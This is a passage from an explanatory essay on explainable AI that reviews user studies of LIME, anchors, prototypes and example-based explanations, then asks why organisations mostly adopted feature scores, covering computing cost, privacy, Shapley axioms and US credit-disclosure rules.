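An explanation can be accurate and still be useless to its reader. Even a perfect influence estimate would not help the refused applicant if she could not tell why the past borrowers on her screen mattered to her case. Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether an explanation helps, but many skip them. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg et al., 2021) cites a survey of 62 articles on explainable AI, in which 97% stressed that explanations serve a user's need but 41% did not test their explanations on users.

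### What an experiment can measure

Some experiments measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output after seeing explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two ways to test it. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. The refused applicant might predict whether the model would also refuse her brother. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. The applicant might predict whether the model would still refuse her if she cleared her debt.

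Other experiments measure decisions. A loan officer sees the model's advice with an explanation and makes the final choice, and the researchers count how often she is right. This count is easy to misread. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *r* the share of right advice that the officer follows, and *w* the share of wrong advice that she follows. If there are only two possible choices, her accuracy is

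$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the officer follows 70% of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. If an explanation leads her to follow 90% of all advice, her accuracy rises to 82%, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. With a model that is right half the time, the same explanation would leave her accuracy at 50%.

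For this reason, some researchers also measure whether people notice the model's mistakes. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance.

The easiest way to compare explanations is to ask people which one they prefer, how well they think they understand the model, or how much they trust it. Their answers can differ from how they behave.

### Anchors and LIME with 26 students

Ribeiro and colleagues followed their simulated-user tests of anchors with a forward simulation test on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and rearrest data, the students saw 10 predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for 10 new cases. They did the same after seeing one explanation, and again after two. Each student used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other, so about 13 people contributed to each result with explanations. For visual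 question answering, the students predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about a photograph before and after seeing explanations, then repeated the task for another photograph with the other type of explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision is the share of their predictions that were right, and coverage is the share of cases for which they made a prediction. The last column is the product of the two, which is approximately the share of all cases they predicted correctly.

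| Task | Explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per prediction | Correct, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 44% |
| Income | One LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 61% |
| Income | One anchor | 100% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 43% |
| Income | Two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 71% |
| Income | Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 54% |
| Rearrest | None | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 | 53% |
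| Rearrest | One LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 | 54% |
| Rearrest | One anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 | 24% |
| Rearrest | Two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 | 46% |
| Rearrest | Two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 | 43% |
| First photograph | None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 | 24% |
| First photograph | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 | 41% |
| First photograph | Anchors | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 | 30% |
| Second photograph | None | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 | 21% |
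| Second photograph | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 | 41% |
| Second photograph | Anchors | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 | 27% |

Students' predictions were clearly more precise with anchors than with LIME in four of the six comparisons. LIME matched anchors after one explanation on the rearrest data and after two on the income data. Students with anchors were faster in all six, taking 21% to 72% less time per prediction. They also recognised when a rule did not apply to a case and usually declined to answer. LIME sometimes led students to answer too readily. For the first photograph, they answered far more questions with LIME than without explanations, but their precision fell slightly.

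However, students with LIME answered more cases and got more right in every comparison, so which format did better depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is. If a wrong prediction cancels out a right one, anchors do better in three comparisons and LIME in the other three. If mistakes are much worse than "I don't know", anchors have a clearer advantage, except after two explanations on the income data, where both groups got about 8% of all cases wrong but the LIME group got many more right.

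In a poll afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and many commented that applying a rule was easier than combining weights. Twenty-four expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but did better with anchors.

The comparison with no explanation is weaker evidence than the comparison between formats, because the round without explanations always came first and the students may have improved with practice. Their precision with LIME on the rearrest data fell from 98.1% to 72.9% after a second explanation. The second explanation might have misled them, but with about 13 people and 10 cases each, chance could also account for some of the drop.

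### Prototypes and criticisms with four people

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic's examples on a different kind of task. In each question, people assigned a new picture to one of six groups within a species, such as red foxes and kit foxes. They saw the groups as all their images (100 for each group), prototypes, prototypes with criticisms, or randomly chosen images. The last three used the same number of images.

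| What participants saw | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |

Only four people took part, all men. Each answered 18 scored questions across the four conditions, for 72 answers in total. If the answers were split equally among the conditions, the difference between prototypes with and without criticisms is about two answers. Criticisms also made people slower. Kim and colleagues called the experiment a pilot study and planned a larger one.

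One reviewer of the paper by Kim and colleagues noted that people might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. The condition with random images does not rule this out, because it had no prototypes. Participants also had to identify the real group of each fox, so the task did not involve a model's predictions. The results suggest that a few well-chosen examples can describe a collection better than the whole collection can, but people could do well on this test without learning anything about a model.

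### Predicting the model without skipping any cases

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to remove several advantages that explanations had in earlier tests. In forward simulation, participants saw explanations only for cases they were not tested on, because a LIME explanation of a test case would reveal the model's output. Participants predicted the model's output for the same cases before and after seeing explanations. The model was right on half of the cases, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true answer. They also had to answer every question.

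The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers about two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted incomes from tabular data. Each participant used LIME, anchors, prototypes, a "decision boundary" explanation (which shows the edits that would flip the prediction), or a combination of all four. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. An asterisk marks changes that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

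| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

LIME helped with the income data and prototypes helped with counterfactual simulation, while anchors brought no significant gain anywhere. Both successes are tentative. With 20 comparisons, we would expect one significant result by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain on the income data runs from 2.4 to 20.1 points, and only about four people tested each method on each dataset. Hase and Bansal advise caution for the same reason. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that no format brings large, dependable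 gains than it is for any ranking of the formats.

The prototype result has another complication. Hase and Bansal built a separate network that classifies by prototypes, like ProtoPNet, and showed participants each prototype together with feature scores. These participants were therefore predicting a different model from the other participants, with help from two kinds of explanation at once.

One test case shows why a rule can fail in counterfactual simulation. The network classified a review containing the phrase "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". Replacing that word with "teary" and changing two others made the network classify the review as negative. The anchor didn't help people predict this, because it describes only reviews that contain "bittersweet". LIME didn't help either, because it gave the changed words tiny weights, which suggested that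 the prediction would stay positive. Only seven of 13 answers were correct after explanations. Hase and Bansal concluded that explanations need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones.

In another case, LIME and prototypes both helped. A review said that a film "sucks" but has "a funny moment or two", and the altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME's positive weights for "funny" and "moment" suggested that the network would still classify the review as positive. The closest prototype was a lukewarm review with a similar structure. With these two formats, correct answers rose from three to five out of six.

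Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME and the combination received the highest average ratings for both kinds of data. But the ratings did not predict whether a participant answered correctly. For the income data, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. A small positive link remains possible, but the ratings were a weak basis for choosing the best explanation.

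### Rules against examples for insulin doses

Van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples in two experiments. Participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and decided, with advice from a system, whether to take more or less insulin than usual. The researchers chose healthy people because patients would have brought their own habits to the task. In each experiment, 15 people received rules, 15 received examples and 15 received no explanation.

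Both formats contrasted the advice with an alternative. A rule might be that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. The example version described one similar past day on which the same advice proved correct, and another on which different advice was correct.

To measure understanding, the first experiment gave participants 18 practice cases and then 30 new situations. For each new situation, they predicted the advice and named the factor that would decide it. People with rules identified the deciding factor more often than the other two groups, while people with examples did no better than those without explanations. The three groups did not differ significantly in predicting the advice. With so few people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

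People given rules also reported understanding the system better than people given no explanation. However, participants' self-reported understanding did not correlate significantly with how well they predicted the system's advice (−0.007) or identified the deciding factor (0.19).

In the second experiment, the system used partly wrong thresholds. For example, the correct choice was a higher dose above 26 °C, but the system used a threshold of 31 °C. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and the advice was correct in two thirds of the cases. They then made 30 decisions with the system's help. People shown rules or examples followed the advice more often than people shown no explanation, and the effect was stronger for examples. Neither format significantly improved their decisions.

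The explanations were faithful to the system, including its faults. A rule that gave the threshold as 31 °C described the system correctly, but that threshold was wrong for insulin. To benefit from the rule, participants would have had to remember from practice that the system failed between 26 and 31 °C. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that both formats gave details about a single decision without the reasons behind it.

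The system in these experiments consisted of a few thresholds, which is the ideal case for a rule. An anchor would describe a neural network less completely, so rules may have a smaller advantage in identifying the deciding factor in practice.

### Examples beside pictures

Feature scores for images usually appear as a heat map, which colours the regions that mattered most to the prediction. *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heat maps with the training images nearest to the one being classified. In the study, 320 lay people and 11 experts decided whether a network's label for a photograph was right. Heat maps were no more effective than nearest examples. When the photographs showed similar breeds of dog, people who used heat maps did worse than the network did alone.

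Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) developed HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), a procedure for testing whether visual explanations help people make decisions. With nearly 1,000 participants, they evaluated two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with the heat-map method Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that classifies by adding up evidence from small patches. Explanations from all four methods made people trust predictions, even wrong ones, and did not help them distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. People also judged similarity differently from the prototype networks. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown this semantic gap by manipulating images, and Kim, Meister and colleagues found it in the judgements of ordinary viewers.

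A prototype network finds a best match for any picture it receives, so its explanations for right and wrong predictions look much alike. Both show a patch of the photograph beside a patch from the predicted species. A person can detect an error only by noticing that the patches do not match, which is hard for someone who does not know the birds.

The kind of example can also affect how people judge a system. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) reports a test of two kinds with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a network guesses what it is. Normative examples were other people's drawings of the object the user meant to draw. Comparative examples were the drawings of other objects that looked most similar to the user's drawing. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who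 saw normative examples felt that they understood the system better and rated its abilities more highly. Comparative examples did not always improve opinions of the system, perhaps because they sometimes exposed its limits.

These findings reflect users' opinions, not their performance. If comparative examples do expose the network's limits, they may be more useful for judging when it will fail, even though users think less of the system after seeing them.

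In one study of two prediction tasks, people made better decisions with examples than with feature-based explanations. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked participants to think aloud while they decided with a model's help. Feature-based explanations did not improve decisions and increased over-reliance on the model. With examples, people and model together outperformed either one alone. Chen, Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to how participants used their intuition about the outcome, the features and the model's limits to override its predictions.

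This appears to contradict the insulin experiment, in which examples made people follow wrong advice. One possible reason for the difference is that the insulin explanations always included a past case in which the same advice had proved correct, so they gave people no reason to doubt it. By contrast, if the lender's officer sees that four out of five similar past borrowers repaid, she has reason to doubt a refusal.

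### What people prefer

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, ran the largest comparison of preferences among these formats. They recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each question showed an input, the class a neural network predicted for it, and two explanations, and participants chose the better explanation. The inputs were small photographs, tweets, recordings of spoken words and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The researchers wrote their own program, ExMatchina, to produce the example-based explanations. It finds the training examples whose representations in the network's last convolutional layer are most similar to the input's.

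The table gives the percentage of questions in which participants chose each method when it was one of the two options. A dash means the researchers did not test the method on that kind of data.

| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Speech | ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| Anchors | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
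| Grad-CAM++ heat maps | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Saliency maps | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |

Participants preferred examples by a wide margin for everything except text, where they preferred LIME and SHAP. Jeyakumar and colleagues noticed that the nearest tweets often seemed unrelated to the one being explained, whereas the nearest pictures usually showed the same kind of object in a similar position. Anchors came last for text, although 21 of the 26 students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study had preferred them to LIME. Those students had just used the explanations to make predictions and had found rules quicker to apply, while the online participants only looked at the explanations.

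Participants in this study did not have to predict or decide anything, so the results show which explanations look convincing to people without technical training. A faithful explanation can look unconvincing. Jeyakumar and colleagues observed that heat maps and similar methods sometimes highlighted the sky in a picture of an aeroplane, or a silent stretch of a recording, and they suspect that this made the methods less popular. But if the network does recognise aeroplanes by the sky, the heat map shows a fault an engineer would want to know about. The nearest training example would show another aeroplane, probably also against the sky, and viewers could easily miss the fault.

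According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), one reviewer saw the study as a good first step but objected that evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem. The other reviewers still found the study interesting enough to accept.

Poché and colleagues write, based partly on user studies, that researchers have "validated" the superiority of examples over several other formats. They also report that people generally find similar examples more convincing. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger. In the insulin experiment, examples were convincing even when the advice was wrong.

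Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the link between preference and performance in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They ran two online experiments and one in-person study, comparing example-based and rule-based explanations. Participants' trust and preferences did not predict how well they made decisions with the system's help, and neither did the results of a proxy task, in which people predicted the AI's output from the explanation instead of making the decision themselves.

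The finding about proxy tasks limits what we can conclude from the simulatability experiments. Anchors helped students predict a model's outputs precisely, but a loan officer with anchors would not necessarily make better decisions. The insulin experiments fit this pattern, because rules helped people name the factor behind the advice but did not help them decide when to ignore it.

### Why the results differ

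Much of the disagreement about anchors comes from whether studies let participants decline to answer. A rule is most useful to somebody who can say "I don't know" when it does not apply. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every question. Because anchors often cover only a small part of the data, participants whose rule did not apply had to guess, much like participants without an explanation. Which test is more realistic depends on the user. An auditor looking for cases where the model's behaviour is predictable can skip the rest, but an applicant who wants to know about her next application cannot skip that case.

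Results also depend on how people interpret each type of data. Columns in a table have names and meanings, so readers can make sense of a list of weights, and LIME's only significant gain in Hase and Bansal's experiment came on the tabular income data. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network, but not what it detected there. A similar picture is easier to understand, which helps explain why examples were so popular for photographs. Heat maps were also no better than examples when people had to check labels. For text, LIME was popular for tweets but raised accuracy by only one point for film reviews. These two studies used different texts and participants, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat popularity as a sign of usefulness.

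Whether examples help depends on when people see them. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 explained cases and then made predictions without looking back. Some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. Prototypes helped only in the counterfactual test, where the explanation appeared beside the case. A rule with one or two conditions is easier to remember than a set of examples, but a long rule loses this advantage. Van der Waa and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied too much on a system when its rules had too many factors, and too much on themselves when the rules had too few.

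Participants' knowledge also varied. Ribeiro and colleagues tested machine learning students, and Hase and Bansal screened their participants to make sure they understood the explanations, which involve probabilities. Lay people took part in the insulin and online studies. An example requires no knowledge of statistics, but judging whether it resembles the case may require knowledge of the subject. Most online participants, unlike cardiologists, cannot see whether two ECGs are alike in the way that matters. Jeyakumar and colleagues did not expect participants to understand the ECGs, so they gave them the true label in the check questions about those recordings.

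The studies also differ in what they compared rules and examples with, and some left out counterfactual explanations, which show what would change a prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a test with 286 participants that compared feature importance, decision trees, counterfactuals, examples and other formats with no explanation, and highlights the benefits of counterfactuals.

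These experiments used prototypes or similar cases, not training examples chosen by their influence on the model, so their results may not carry over to influential examples. The training images that most helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish included pictures of dogs. People asked to choose the better explanation would probably prefer another fish, although the dogs are better evidence of how the network learned. The natural test for influential examples is whether they help an engineer find a fault in the data sooner. Koh and Liang simulated such a test with an inspector searching for wrongly labelled emails. The simulation assumed that the inspector would recognise a wrong label on reaching it, but a real inspector might not.

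## Why did organisations mostly adopt feature scores?

Organisations have adopted feature scores far more widely than rules or examples, although the experiments with users did not show that scores help people more. The most detailed early evidence of this adoption comes from Bhatt and colleagues (2020), who interviewed about 30 people at some 20 organisations and listed eight selected deployments in a table.

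| Field | Purpose of the model | Explanation | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predict loan repayment | Feature scores | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Assess risk | Feature scores | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Flag malicious reviews | Feature scores | Content moderators |
| Finance | Distribute cash | Feature scores | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Detect smiles | Feature scores | Engineers |
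| Content moderation | Judge the sentiment of posts | Feature scores | Engineers |
| Healthcare | Check applications for Medicare | Counterfactuals | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Detect objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Engineers |

Six of the eight used feature scores, most commonly Shapley values, and none used rules, prototypes or influential examples. Organisations were interested in influential examples, and over half preferred influence functions for finding the training examples behind a prediction, but only one had deployed them.

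The sample was small and unusual. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than most companies. About half were academic or non-profit, and some interviewees were professors describing their consulting work. The study may also have missed some uses of rules, because when the interviewers asked what types of explanation an organisation had used, their examples were feature-based, sample-based, counterfactual and natural-language explanations, but not rules. Bhatt and colleagues classed prototypes as a global technique and concentrated on local ones, although they reported that no interviewee had deployed a global technique.

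Later studies found a similar pattern. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) is based on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies. Many had experimented with LIME and SHAP, and they were often uneasy about both. One data scientist found that LIME gave very different results when he changed the random seed, while SHAP was consistent. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. SHAP and LIME were the usual tools, and two people used rules. Eight reported no standard practice for explaining models.

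Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in language processing for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* and found that eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used methods based on gradients. The other methods they named were attention scores, word representations designed to be explainable, and decision trees. Eleven of the 15 said the methods were insufficient for their goals.

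The most recent figures come from a survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. Of 34 people who had worked with post-hoc explanations, 24 had used feature scores in a recent project, nine had used counterfactuals and three had used training data attribution. The published results have no category for rules or prototypes. Seven in ten respondents worked at universities, and fewer than one in five worked in industry.

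All three interview studies that followed the one by Bhatt and colleagues recruited participants partly through personal contacts, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate how common a method is across industry. In all of them, though, feature scores were the most common method by a wide margin.

### The insurer that tried influence functions

Bhatt and colleagues describe one insurance organisation, which they call Organisation F, that used influence functions. It hoped to identify customers whose premiums might rise because of their driving history, and to show drivers how it priced similar people's premiums. To do this, it looked for the past drivers who had most influenced the model's prediction for each customer.

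The calculation needs the Hessian, and it took so long that the organisation struggled to give customers an answer. When it let the calculation finish, many of the influential drivers were outliers whose unusual records affected everyone's predictions. A customer with one minor accident and a customer with none might both have seen the same few extreme records. The organisation could not use these drivers as explanations because they were unlike any customer. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that influence functions might be more useful for finding outliers than for explaining decisions to customers.

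A faster calculation would have solved only the first problem. Relative influence, published in 2020, gives outliers less weight and might have helped with the second. The organisation also seems to have chosen a method that did not match its aim of showing customers similar drivers, because the most influential training examples need not be similar to the case being explained. A nearest-neighbour search finds similar drivers directly and needs no Hessian.

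### Computing cost

The amount of computation required clearly held back influence functions. Organisation F's delays are direct evidence, and Bhatt and colleagues' short summary of their interviews describes finding the important training examples as computationally infeasible at scale. But methods that needed less computation soon existed, such as representer points in 2018 and TracIn in 2020. If computation had been the only obstacle, one would expect more than three of the 34 respondents to have used training data attribution by 2026, even in a sample of mostly academics.

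Computing time and memory are a weaker explanation for the low use of rules. Searching for a rule can take up to a few minutes, which may be too slow for a customer waiting for an answer online, but an engineer checking a dozen cases could wait. Feature scores can be slow too. Dhaini and colleagues' specialists complained about the computing time and memory that their existing methods needed. A research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that methods designed to work with any model, such as SHAP, were "likely overkill" for some traditional models. These people used feature scores anyway, so similar demands are unlikely to have kept organisations from using rules.

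For prototypes, cost explains almost nothing. A program can choose them once for a whole dataset, and the greedy search is quick.

### Training data and privacy

Influential examples are other people's records, which is a good reason not to show them to customers. Three organisations raised a broader privacy concern with Bhatt and colleagues, because people can sometimes use explanations, including feature scores, to learn about the model or its training data.

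Privacy cannot explain why engineers rarely used influential examples, since they usually have access to the training data. The need for data is not a reason to prefer scores to rules, because methods of both kinds need it. Alibi's anchors for tables need a representative sample of the training data, according to its documentation, and SHAP needs a set of cases for averaging over the features it treats as unknown. Privacy probably discouraged some organisations from showing examples to customers, but the interviews do not show that it determined which method they chose.

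### Adding and averaging scores

A score is a number, so an analyst can average it over many people. Consider the first hypothetical lender, which refuses anyone with a missed payment and either high debt or a short time in the job. Three equally common groups of applicants are refused, and their SHAP scores are:

| Refused applicants | Missed payment | Debt | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt, short time in job | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
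| Missed payment and high debt only | 0.417 | 0.292 | −0.083 |
| Missed payment and short time in job only | 0.417 | −0.083 | 0.292 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.097 | 0.097 |

The last row fits on one bar chart, and a risk analyst can see at once that missed payments matter most. Organisation A, which explained credit-risk models for financial institutions, planned to use such averages to show what mattered most across everyone refused a loan.

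Scores are also easy to compare with other numbers. In a separate set of interviews, about needs rather than current practice, one data scientist could already measure how much each feature's values were drifting over time. The team wanted to know which drifting features had a large effect on the model. An analyst with a list of scores can find out by comparing them with the drift measurements. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees ranked features by importance and found that the top ones were usually obvious, but that the business might learn something new from the fifth or sixth.

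The rules "missed payment and high debt" and "missed payment and short time in job" can't be averaged. But a small set of rules can also summarise many cases, and these two describe every refusal by this lender exactly. The average scores don't show this pattern, or that the level of debt counted in favour of a third of refused applicants.

Even feature scores can be usefully averaged only for some kinds of data. Organisation B used heat maps to check a model that detects drivers' facial expressions. Its vice president of AI said that combining them across videos gave little information, because the same pixel shows different things in different frames. The engineers still used the heat maps to examine individual mistakes. Averaging is an advantage for tables, and at least one organisation planned to use it, but it is conjecture that this made organisations choose scores over rules.

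### The appeal of Shapley's axioms

Lundberg and Lee's proof that only Shapley values satisfy a particular set of properties gave SHAP a mathematical justification that LIME lacked. Bhatt and colleagues list this rigorous motivation among their conclusions about feature scores, along with the ease of deploying approximate versions. In three of the eight deployments, those whose readers were loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, organisations judged explanations by one of these properties, completeness, which means that the scores add up to the prediction being explained. Even a precise rule cannot pass this test, because it has no scores to add up.

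The axioms may explain why organisations chose SHAP over LIME, but they are a poor explanation for choosing scores over rules. LIME lacks these guarantees, yet it was the second most common method among Dhaini and colleagues' specialists. Organisation A objected to LIME on practical grounds, saying that its explanations were often unexpected and did not match human intuition. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people why they had chosen their method, 53% cited ease of use or good documentation, 47% cited popularity, and 29% cited support from rigorous research and testing.

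### Engineers as the main readers

Engineers were the main readers in five of the eight deployments. They mostly used explanations to check their models, and very few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by the decisions. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, which allowed several answers, 62% of respondents had intended their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, and 29% for people without expertise.

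Feature scores suit much of this work. One data scientist with 60 features wondered whether five would work as well, and ranking the features by importance is a natural place to start. At Organisation B, a model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. A single heat map can reveal this kind of fault. In financial institutions that worked with Organisation A, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before a model's launch to check that it relied on the same features as a person would.

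Scores also fit how organisations already discuss models. At some of the companies in Hong and colleagues' study, particularly in heavily regulated industries, data scientists and auditors wrote a "model white paper" explaining each feature and why using it did not risk breaking the law. Some data scientists also went through lists of variables with business staff before building a model. Feature scores explain a prediction in the same terms, though no interviewee gave this as the reason for choosing them.

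Influential examples can be as useful to engineers as feature scores, as Koh and Liang's hospital experiment showed, so the audience does not explain their low use. One of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees thought a useful explanation might point out "data samples that influence wrong decisions", but none of the methods the interviewees reported using does this. The obstacle was more likely the difficulty of getting this information than a lack of interest from engineers.

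### What US credit rules ask for

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender in the United States that refuses an application to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the official interpretation of the regulation. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), on credit decisions that use complex algorithms, repeated that the reasons must be specific. A lender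 can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

Feature scores provide something close to a short list of factors, and the official interpretation gives lenders that use a credit scoring system two acceptable ways to rank the factors. Both identify those on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for only those whose total score was at or just above the passing mark.

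The second hypothetical lender uses a simple sum, which starts at −0.25 and adds 0.917 for a missed payment and 0.167 each for high debt and a short time in the job. Suppose it refuses anyone whose total is above 0.7. The applicants who only just pass have a missed payment but neither of the other two problems, with a total of 0.667. The refused applicant has all three problems, and her factors are worse than the averages by these amounts:

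| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.458 | 0 |
| High debt | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Short time in job | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The first column is identical to her SHAP scores, so a lender with a model of this kind could move to SHAP without changing its approach. In the second column, the principal reasons would instead be her debt and her short time in the job, because the applicants who just passed had missed payments too. The regulation allows either method, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully give her different reasons.

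The regulation does not require feature scores. It accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two examples, and the interpretation does not forbid taking the reasons from a rule. Some lenders refuse applicants automatically because of a single factor, such as bankruptcy, and must then disclose that factor, which amounts to a rule with one condition. Anchors are a riskier choice for a more complex model. For the first lender's applicant, chance determines whether the rule cites her debt or her short time in the job, but a lender must not omit a principal reason. Prototypes and influential borrowers do not name any factors, so a lender could show them only alongside its reasons.

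These requirements probably encouraged US lenders to use feature scores, but the evidence is indirect. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that staff needed to justify refusals to customers and also wanted to know how to turn a refusal into an approval. Many practitioners in that study gave compliance as a reason for wanting interpretable models. Only three of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' mostly academic sample had regulatory compliance as a goal. Four of Habiba and colleagues' interviewees cited legal requirements, but all four worked in Germany, where the CFPB's rules do not apply. Credit law cannot explain why feature scores were also the usual choice for detecting smiles and moderating content.

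### Software, ease of use and popularity

Organisations could get software for rules and prototypes early on. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry on anchors lists the original researchers' code, dated February 2018, and Alibi, dated February 2019, both before Bhatt and colleagues published their interviews. Alibi's anchors work on tables, text and images, and return example inputs for which the rule fails, which could help an engineer judge the rule's limits. IBM's open-source toolkit AI Explainability 360 includes the prototype method ProtoDash.

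Having software available was therefore not enough. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry (2026)*, a review of empirical research, reports that organisations have used IBM's toolkit more in recent years. But the toolkit also includes feature-score methods, so this increase does not show that anyone runs ProtoDash. The same review finds that practitioners increasingly adapt LIME and SHAP for their own audiences.

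Ease of use may matter more than availability. A user of Alibi's anchors can adjust six search settings and must also choose how the program replaces words or divides up pictures. The Alan Turing Institute says that dividing numbers into ranges can create arbitrary thresholds, and that the search may find no suitable rule if the precision requirement is too strict. LIME and SHAP avoid this last problem because they always return feature scores, even when a weighted sum describes the model badly.

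The survey evidence on ease is indirect, because Moshkovitz and colleagues asked why people had chosen a specific method within their chosen class of methods. The answers can help explain why someone used SHAP rather than another kind of feature score, but not why they used feature scores at all. Users of the popular methods also had difficulties. More than a quarter did not know how to set a method's parameters, and Dhaini and colleagues' specialists complained that developers had stopped maintaining some of the libraries.

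Popularity could have kept feature scores ahead once they had a lead. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 18% were mainly about feature scores or saliency maps, compared with less than 3% about data attribution. In a small check, the model's answers matched the researchers' own 88% of the time. More papers on a method bring more tutorials, more software and more colleagues who know it, which makes the method an easy choice for the next project. Dhaini and colleagues also link the wide use of SHAP and LIME in practice to their extensive use in research. This account is plausible but doesn't explain how the lead began, because MMD-critic and influence functions are as old as LIME and SHAP.

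### Did experiments with users influence the choice?

Mixed results from user experiments gave organisations little reason to switch from feature scores, but probably did not cause the original choice. Some of the main experiments, such as Hase and Bansal's and van der Waa and colleagues', appeared only after Bhatt and colleagues' interviews. Most organisations were also not comparing formats through such experiments. Many treated the judgement of experts in the field as the standard for a good explanation, and the benefit they reported was finding where the model and the experts disagreed.

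Little had changed by 2026. Of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents, only four had tested their explanations in a user study. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of them assumed so because the explanations matched expectations. Judging this way favours explanations that look familiar, whether or not they describe the model well.

### Where people did use rules and examples

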